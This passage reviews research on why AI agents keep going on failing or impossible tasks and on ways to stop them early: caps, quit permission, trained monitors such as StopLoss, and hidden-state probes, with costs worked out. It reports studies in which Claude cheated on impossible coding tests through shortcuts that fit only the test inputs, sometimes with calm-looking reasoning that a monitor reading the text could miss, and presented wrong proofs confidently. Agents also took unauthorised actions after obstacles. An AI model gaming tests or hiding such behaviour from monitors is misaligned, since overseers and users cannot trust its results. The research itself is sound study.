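An agent's record also contains its failed steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether mistakes in that record cause more mistakes. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number, and named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning, and every step was feasible.

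Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. If a model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, its chance of getting *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ. For that chance to be one half after 15 steps, *p* would have to be about 95.5 per cent. Accuracy on the first step was well above that, so accuracy per step must have fallen as the runs went on.

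Accuracy could fall during a long task simply because the record gets longer, so Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 remained almost perfect. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue text, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a long series of wrong answers.

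Earlier wrong answers lowered accuracy in larger models too, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without reasoning, removing the earlier history reduced the loss, and asking them to check their answers did not eliminate it.

Self-conditioning might explain why some agents repeat failed commands, since a record full of such commands could make another one more likely. But the experiment measured errors, and the models had no option to stop. The effect also disappeared in this test when models reasoned before acting, as many current agents do. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a separate 2025 study in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover, but that doesn't show that an agent will persist with a failing tool.

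### Sunk costs and repetition

A sunk cost is money or effort that nobody can recover. A person shows a sunk-cost effect if past investment makes them continue when the prospects alone would favour stopping. An agent that repeats a failed search may seem to show the same effect, but it may instead be repeating a pattern in its record or still expect the search to work. To identify a sunk-cost effect, researchers have to vary the past investment while keeping the prospects the same.

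*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tests the effect of earlier investment with short written scenarios. Mentioning an earlier investment did not change gpt-oss-120B's assessment of the prospects, while the corresponding effect in humans is around 35 percentage points. But the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which an agent in the middle of a run usually has to discover for itself.

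In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted a classic business experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini. The model chose one of two company divisions for a $10 million investment, received that division's results and then divided another $20 million between the two. People tend to put the most into a failing division when they made the first choice themselves. o4-mini gave the failing division slightly less when it had made the first choice itself (an average of $4.65 million) than when a predecessor had made it ($5.18 million).

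The results changed when the researchers added other people or pressures. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated their commitment in 99.2 per cent of trials. When one copy decided and the other only advised, the rate was 46.2 per cent. In another scenario, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years and gave the division an average of 69 per cent of a new investment.

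The executive scenario is weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect. The character's stock options depended on the failing division, so investing in it could have been in the character's interest. The character was also worried about losing the job, was going through a divorce and had a child's university fees to pay. Because all of these pressures were in one prompt, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The result for two equal agents is more relevant to systems in which several agents plan together, although it comes from one model and one type of decision.

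Xiao and Yu (2026) ran the closest test for agents with tools in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They created collections of 19 to 29 fictional documents, each with a question that required the agent to connect several facts. Before the agent started, they inserted into its record either ten steps of fruitless searching or, for comparison, a neutral history with the same length and structure. The agent then had 12 tool calls. Xiao and Yu counted it as having changed strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive line of inquiry.

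The researchers also tested whether it mattered who had done the fruitless work by describing identical steps as either the agent's own or someone else's. In a separate experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The table gives the results in percentage points, and a negative number means the effect went in the opposite direction.

| Model | Fall in switching after a dead end, compared with neutral work | Fall in switching when the work was its own, compared with someone else's | Fall in correct answers after a wrong suggestion |
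|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | –1.5 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | –0.5 | –1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | –2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | –2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 2.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | –8.0 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | –3.0 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | –0.5 | 21.5 |

After neutral work, all nine models except Qwen3-Next changed strategy at some point in every run. After a dead end, those eight models did so in 83 to 100 per cent of runs. The dead end had a small effect on most of them and a very large effect on Qwen3-Next. A longer record alone made no difference to the eight models, so it was the content of the dead end that reduced switching.

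Xiao and Yu detected no difference in how often agents switched between work presented as their own and work presented as someone else's. If agents were reluctant to waste their own investment, they should have switched less often when the work was theirs. The result therefore fits repetition better than a human-like sunk-cost effect, although the researchers, not the agents, had written the "own" work.

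The measure also does not account for delay. An agent that changes strategy on its twelfth call counts the same as one that changes on its first, although the later one may have wasted 11 calls.

A wrong suggestion from the user affected several models more than the dead end did. The share of GPT-5.6 Luna's runs in which any search found evidence against the suggestion fell by 55.5 percentage points. Haiku 4.5's searches found such evidence as often as before, but it gave fewer correct answers. A user who names the wrong cause of a fault could mislead an agent in either way. Devin similarly kept examining the setup script its user had pointed to. Telling agents to look for opposing evidence did not reliably help, and in some tests they opened more of it but became less accurate.

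A model can also persist too long in a game that has no dead end written into it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapted a game in which players fill fishing nets with three kinds of sea animal and should sometimes abandon one goal for a better one. People tend to keep a goal too long, and GPT-5 did so even more. When it switched, it chose the best alternative as efficiently as people did, but it filled fewer nets on average. GPT-5 may have persisted because it was repeating its last choice rather than protecting its progress.

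### Pressure on impossible tasks

Repeated failure also changes activity inside the model. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, such as fear or pride. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. They could then measure these patterns while the model worked, or artificially strengthen or weaken them (called steering).

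One test used coding tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. In one task, Claude had to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. Activity in the "desperate" pattern rose after each failure and peaked when Claude considered a shortcut that worked only for the numbers in the tests. The activity fell once the shortcut had passed the tests.

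That rise and fall is only an observation, but the steering experiment tested whether the patterns change the model's behavior. Across a set of similar tasks, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less. The post's text gives the direction of these changes but not the rates. It also does not report whether calmer runs ended with the model saying the task was impossible or with more failed attempts. The finding is therefore about how the model responds to an impossible task and may not apply to how long it keeps working, since cheating can make the tests pass and end a run sooner.

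The model's written output did not reliably reflect its internal activity. Weakening the "calm" pattern produced outbursts in capital letters, but strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating just as much, sometimes with reasoning that looked composed. An operator who looks for signs of panic in the text could miss these cases. In another example, the "desperate" pattern became active when Claude noticed how quickly it was using its token budget. Anthropic did not test whether this made the model stop sooner or later.

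Anthropic states that none of this shows whether a model feels anything. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the patterns may track the model's situation, such as having few options left, rather than emotions. People often describe such situations in emotional language, so a pattern taken from emotional stories would respond to them. On this view, running out of options could cause both the "desperate" activity and the cheating, and steering could work because the pattern overlaps with the model's representation of its situation.

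Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model tried to prove something unprovable. "Desperate" activity rose during its genuine attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. After a moment of doubt, "hopeful" and "satisfied" activity rose as the model confidently presented a wrong proof. A fall in "desperate" activity may therefore mean only that the agent has found a way to finish. In other tests of the same model, patterns linked to positive emotions increased destructive actions, while those linked to negative emotions reduced them, so making an agent more cheerful could cause new problems.

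### What developers ask for

Published advice from OpenAI and Anthropic describes agents that persist with some restraint. OpenAI says Astra respects the boundaries of its task, fills in routine gaps and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. For developers who find that it asks too many questions, OpenAI provides sample prompts that encourage it to act instead. Anthropic suggests teaching models not to associate failed software tests with desperation, and including examples of resilience under pressure in the training text. The choice of examples would matter, because resilience could mean calmly reporting that a task is impossible or trying again.

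Both companies have practical reasons to limit persistence, since agents that kept working past an obstacle have sometimes taken unauthorised actions. But the persistence wording in OpenAI's guides mostly defines success as solving the problem, and gives the agent no instructions for a problem it cannot solve. A developer who copies that wording has to specify what counts as sufficient evidence that a task is impossible, and what the agent should report when it finds that evidence.

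## Tests of stopping agents early

Changing an agent's instructions makes it more or less persistent in general, but an operator wants to stop only the failing runs. Researchers have tested four ways to do this, which differ in what they observe and what they cost.

| Approach | What it observes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | The steps, tokens or dollars used so far | Almost nothing |
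| Instruction that permits quitting | Whatever the agent itself has read | A few extra lines of input at each step |
| Separate monitor | The text of recent steps, or the probability of each token the agent wrote | From under 1 per cent of the cost of the runs to more than the runs themselves |
| Internal-state predictor | Numbers that the model computes as it works | Little computation, but it needs access to the model's internals |

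### Fixed caps

In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that fits on a high-end laptop, take up to 100 steps on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 94, all within 60 steps, so a 60-step cap would have lost no successes. The researchers could learn this only by letting runs continue past step 60.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared caps with a small trained monitor that reads the bug report and the last eight steps. They set both to stop at most about 5 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, the cap saved 11.4 per cent of all tokens and the monitor saved 20.4 per cent. With a limit of 25 per cent, the cap saved 33.7 per cent and the monitor saved 49.0 per cent.

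The cap saves fewer tokens partly because it stops runs later. With Qwen3.5-9B, both methods caught 34.7 per cent of failed runs under the 5 per cent limit, but the monitor caught them earlier and saved 15.7 per cent of tokens, compared with 10.9 per cent for the cap. Still, a well-chosen cap saved more than half as many tokens as the monitor without reading anything. Even a loose cap would have limited the largest bills described earlier.

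### Permission to quit

Two studies from 2025 give early results on letting agents quit. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models in five simulated environments, including household chores, science experiments and text games. In one version, an added instruction let the agent exit when it had finished or saw no prospect of progress. In another, a separate call to the same model reviewed the record after every step and returned a yes or no on whether the agent should exit. The table shows the results for ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks with a 40-step limit.

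| Model | Average steps: no exit / instruction / separate check | Success: no exit / instruction / separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 / 15.9 / 9.6 | 23.1% / 14.2% / 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.0 / 13.8 / 13.4 | 76.1% / 61.2% / 70.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8 / 23.9 / 24.9 | 20.9% / 14.9% / 11.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 25.9 / 17.4 / 20.5 | 58.2% / 31.3% / 57.5% |

Lu and colleagues describe the losses as minor, but the instruction reduced Mistral 24B's successes by almost half. The separate check did better for three of the four models here, but not in every environment. In BabyAI, where the agent moves objects around a grid, it shortened Llama 3.1 8B's average run from 27.1 steps to 6.6, but the success rate fell from 41.1 to 16.1 per cent.

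Requiring both methods to agree was safer but saved fewer steps. With Llama 3.1 70B in ALFWorld, runs fell only from 19.0 to 17.0 steps, and the success rate rose slightly to 80.6 per cent.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, studied whether agents can avoid harm by quitting. They gave 12 models 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Each request left out something important. In one, a user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

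Telling agents that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Listing the situations in which they had to quit raised it by 0.40, while the average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. With the list, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5 quit 12 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B quit none.

The average loss was small, but some models' scores changed more. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell by 0.31, while several weaker models' scores rose. Claude 4 Sonnet's score hardly changed even though it quit most tasks, which suggests that the grader, also a language model, rated its original attempts as little more useful than a refusal. Every scenario contained a hazard, so the study does not measure how often the same instruction would make agents abandon ordinary work. It also does not report how many tokens quitting saved.

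### How StopLoss decides

A monitor can stop an agent that wouldn't quit on its own. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built one for coding agents and named it after the stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment once its price falls to a set level.

The researchers started with completed runs by GPT models on 4,867 software tasks, for which tests had already shown whether each run succeeded. They cut the runs into short excerpts and labelled those from failed runs "abort" and those from successful runs "continue", or "deliver" for the last two steps. This way, nobody has to judge individual steps, but the labels are crude because an early excerpt from a failed run may show good work.

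The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to predict the label from the excerpt. They trained five copies and averaged their scores.

StopLoss checks a run at step 5 and at every third step after that. It reads the step number and the last three actions with their results, shortening long text. The score is the probability the model gives to "abort" relative to the other two labels. The model does not write an explanation, so each check costs about $0.0002.

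A run ends as soon as one score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold for the GPT agent, Liang and colleagues recorded the highest score in each of 90 successful runs. They chose a threshold that would have stopped at most 5 per cent of these runs, or four of them, and kept it fixed for the tests.

### A small saving on one benchmark and many lost successes on another

Liang and colleagues replayed complete runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find where StopLoss would have ended each one. The runs covered 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 213 from SWE-bench Pro. Their main measure is cost per retained solve, which is the total spent on the runs and the monitor divided by the number of successes that remain.

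| Benchmark and agent | Failures stopped | Successes lost | Change in cost per retained solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 of 119 | 3 of 306 | –4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 326 | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 of 69 | 40 of 144 | –24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 106 | 9 of 107 | –30.6% |

With Luna on Verified, StopLoss saved 4.5 per cent and kept 99.0 per cent of the successes. On Pro, it saved 24.2 per cent but kept only 72.2 per cent of the successes, and it stopped more runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed.

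It could still save money on Pro because the runs it stopped were expensive. Stopping these runs, a third of the total, avoided more than 45 per cent of the spending.

StopLoss was about equally good at ranking runs on both benchmarks. When Liang and colleagues compared excerpts from Luna runs that had cost similar amounts so far, the one from a failed run scored higher about 62 per cent of the time on Verified and 61 per cent on Pro, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

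The problem on Pro was the threshold, which came from a different set of tasks. Successful runs on Pro were longer, with a median of 16 steps instead of 13, so they faced more checks. But the median run faced only one more check, so successful Pro runs probably also received higher scores in general.

Three of Luna's runs show what StopLoss can and cannot detect. In one, the agent was still investigating a problem in the mathematics library SymPy at step 17. StopLoss ended the run, which would have failed, and saved $0.23 of its $0.31 cost. In another SymPy run, the failure score stayed low because the agent's own tests passed and it was ready to finish, but the repair failed the hidden tests. In the third, the agent kept trying to recover a stuck terminal. StopLoss gave the run a very high failure score at step 20, but the agent later produced a correct repair.

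### When stopping pays for itself

Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 70 succeed, for a cost of $1.43 per solve. A monitor that costs $2 in total then stops 15 of the failing runs halfway through. The new cost per solve depends on how many would-be successes the monitor also stops halfway.

| | No stopping | 2 successes stopped | 6 successes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the runs | $100.00 | $91.50 | $89.50 |
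| Cost of monitoring | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Successes left | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Cost per solve | $1.43 | $1.38 | $1.43 |

Four more lost successes are enough to cancel the saving. Liang and colleagues derive the general rule. Let *g* be the share of the original cost that stopping avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the original cost, and *r* the share of successes lost. The new cost per solve divided by the old one is

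(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*)

so stopping lowers the cost per solve only if

*g* > *m* + *r*

With two lost successes, *g* is 8.5 per cent and *m* + *r* is 4.9 per cent. With six, *g* is 10.5 per cent and *m* + *r* is 10.6 per cent.

This rule suits an operator with a fixed budget and an unlimited supply of similar tasks, who can replace a lost success by running another task, but not a user who needs one particular bug repaired. In the example with two lost successes, the operator saves $6.50, or $3.25 for each success lost. If a success is worth more than $3.25, letting every run finish would have been better.

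The result on Verified looks less attractive by the same calculation. Luna's 425 runs cost $28.44 in total. StopLoss saved about $1.55 of this but lost three repairs. That is a saving of roughly 50 cents per lost repair, and most repairs that someone needs are worth more than that.

### Why the best predictor lost money

Liang and colleagues also gave the same excerpts to large general-purpose models and asked them to estimate the probability of failure. Claude Opus 5 made the best predictions in the study when it judged Sonnet's runs on Verified. It gave a failed run a higher probability of failure than a successful one about 75 per cent of the time. The stopping policy based on its predictions stopped 32 of the 99 failed runs and 14 of the 326 successful ones.

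Monitoring with Opus 5 raised the cost per solve by 34.7 per cent. Stopping agents early saved 16.0 per cent of the original cost, but the monitoring added 44.9 per cent. Opus 5 costs more per token than Sonnet 4.6, and it reasoned at length before each estimate. An average check cost nearly 8 cents, more than 300 times as much as a StopLoss check. If the monitoring had been free, the same decisions would have lowered the cost per solve by about 12 per cent.

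On the Pro tasks, where runs were more expensive, Opus 5 did pay for itself, lowering the cost per solve by 26.5 per cent and losing only five successes. StopLoss lowered the cost by 30.6 per cent but lost nine successes, so a user who values each repair highly might prefer Opus 5 for these tasks.

Checking was least worthwhile for cheap agents. On Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks cost $33.20, more than Luna's runs, which cost $28.44.

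### Signals from inside the model

A monitor can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible tokens as it writes, since low probabilities can indicate uncertainty. Pham and colleagues combined the lowest probabilities at each step with the length of the output and how much the agent repeated itself. Their predictor reduced wasted energy by 15 to 20 per cent on hard questions and coding tasks while losing less than 5 per cent of successes. It was no better than guessing for a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B.

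In this study, the energy used by a run that would have succeeded but was stopped early counts as waste, since the user no longer gets a result from it. Waste could therefore increase when the predictor stopped runs too readily.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple statistical predictors, called probes, to estimate an agent's chance of failure after each of its first six actions. The probes' input was the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has read and written so far. The agents crafted items from recipes or bought products in a simulated shop.

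If the operator accepted losing about 10 per cent of successes, the probes saved between 25 and 60 per cent of the generated tokens, depending on the model and environment. With a limit of 5 per cent, they saved between 14 and 45 per cent. In one of the shop tests with the 5 per cent limit, probes saved 41.6 per cent, while a predictor that used only simple measures of visible behaviour, such as output length and the number of error messages, saved 9.9 per cent. This comparison does not show that probes would beat a monitor trained to read the text, such as StopLoss.

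Each additional check raises the risk of stopping a run that would have succeeded. If two checks each stop 2 per cent of successful runs, but not the same ones, they stop 4 per cent in total. Ruan and colleagues therefore set the limits for all six checks together.

They also calculate how much evidence an operator needs before promising a low rate of false aborts. If a monitor truly keeps a share *ρ* of successes, the chance that it keeps all of *n* successful test runs is *ρⁿ*. To be 95 per cent confident that the true share is at least *ρ*, the operator needs this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so

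*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *ρ*

Even if a monitor stops no successful runs in testing, it takes at least 59 such runs to guarantee that it will keep 95 per cent of successes, and 299 to guarantee 99 per cent. The 90 runs used to set StopLoss's threshold could support a guarantee of at most 96.7 per cent. Such a guarantee covers only tasks similar to those tested, so it would not have prevented the losses on Pro.

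The three models in this study have 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. A company that buys access to Claude or GPT normally cannot read the model's hidden states, although the provider could.

### When to restart

Some failing runs have simply gone in a wrong direction, and a new attempt might succeed. Let *V* be the value of a solve. Continuing the run succeeds with chance *q* and costs a further *k*, while a new attempt succeeds with chance *s* and costs *c*. Restarting is better than stopping if *sV* > *c*, and better than continuing if

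(*s* − *q*)*V* > *c* − *k*

A new attempt usually costs more than finishing the old one, so restarting is worthwhile only if the new attempt is more likely to succeed. If the task is infeasible, neither attempt can succeed and restarting only adds to the waste.

Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of restart. In a cold restart, the agent begins again with no trace of the first attempt. In the other, the agent begins with a fresh record but can inspect, apply or ignore the first attempt's code changes, which the instructions describe as unverified. The researchers left the changes themselves out of the agent's initial instructions because they found that written summaries of the first attempt tended to lead the agent to repeat its mistakes.

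The table gives results for Qwen3.6-27B, with the monitor set to stop about 25 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. Costs are per 100 tasks, assuming that an average run costs $1 and that cost is proportional to tokens.

| What happens to a run the monitor flags | Total cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | $51.00 | 50.6 |
| It continues | $100.00 | 66.6 |
| The agent restarts cold | $118.20 | 66.8 |
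| The agent restarts with the old changes available | $143.80 | 71.8 |

The monitor flagged about 39 of every 100 runs. Of those flagged, 41 per cent would have succeeded if they had continued. Restarting them from scratch cost more and raised the success rate only to 42 per cent. Giving the restarted agent access to the old changes raised it to 55 per cent, mostly by saving runs that the monitor had stopped wrongly.

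The best choice depends on what a solve is worth. Stopping saves $49 compared with continuing but loses 16 solves, so it is better if a solve is worth less than about $3.10. Restarting with the old changes costs $43.80 more than continuing and gains 5.2 solves, so it is better if a solve is worth more than about $8.40. Between those values, continuing is best.

Part of the extra cost comes from letting the first attempt continue after the alarm until its next changes are complete, so that the new attempt does not inherit half-finished code. When the researchers cut runs off immediately, the agent failed on 18.8 per cent of the tasks it would have solved if it had not been stopped, compared with 8.8 per cent when they waited.

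In a test by Lu and colleagues, Mistral 24B could exit early and pass the task to a stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which used the remaining steps. This raised success by more than 10 per cent within the same 40-step limit. Llama solved 76.1 per cent of these tasks on its own, so starting with the weaker model makes sense mainly if it is much cheaper.

### What replayed runs leave untested

Researchers estimated most of these savings, including those in BAGEN, by replaying recorded runs. This lets them compare many stopping rules on the same runs, but no user is affected by the stops.

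The calculations count a failed repair as worthless, although a user might have completed it by hand in a few minutes. A user whose run ends early may also start it again, which reduces the saving. But replays don't count the time that an early stop saves or the harmful actions it prevents.

The dollar figures also depend on pricing. Liang and colleagues calculate costs using the full input price for all text. With caching, late steps would often cost less, so stopping them would save less. StopLoss's saving with Luna on Verified would disappear if the cost of monitoring relative to the runs were about four times as high.

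Once a monitor is in place, users might send the agent harder tasks because they expect it to stop in time, and a new version of the model may fail in ways that the monitor wasn't trained to detect. StopLoss, which was trained on GPT runs, already predicted failure less well for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks.

The coding results also do not show whether monitors recognise infeasible tasks. Reviewers had checked the Verified tasks for feasibility, so agents failed mostly because they lacked the ability to solve them.

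*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can predict failure well and still make an agent less successful when its predictions are acted on. The monitor rated failing steps as more likely to fail than successful ones about 94 per cent of the time. When it predicted failure in a live run, the software either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On questions that take several searches to answer, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0 per cent to between 34.7 and 38.5 per cent. Two other models' success rates fell much less or not at all.

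These interventions leave the agent running, so they can confuse it in a way that a plain stop cannot. But they show that even an accurate alarm can do harm, depending on what happens next. If *p* is the share of runs that fail without the monitor, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it ruins, the success rate changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

An intervention therefore helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). Simply stopping an agent never turns a failure into a success, so it can only lower the success rate.

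Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a live pilot of 50 tasks. In their pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89 per cent of the time, and the intervention rescued 12 per cent of failures and ruined 56 per cent of successes. At those rates, the intervention helps overall if the agent fails more than 82 per cent of the time, so they expected a benefit. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best intervention raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. But at that failure rate, one pass through 50 tasks produces only about five successes, too few to measure precisely what share the intervention ruins.
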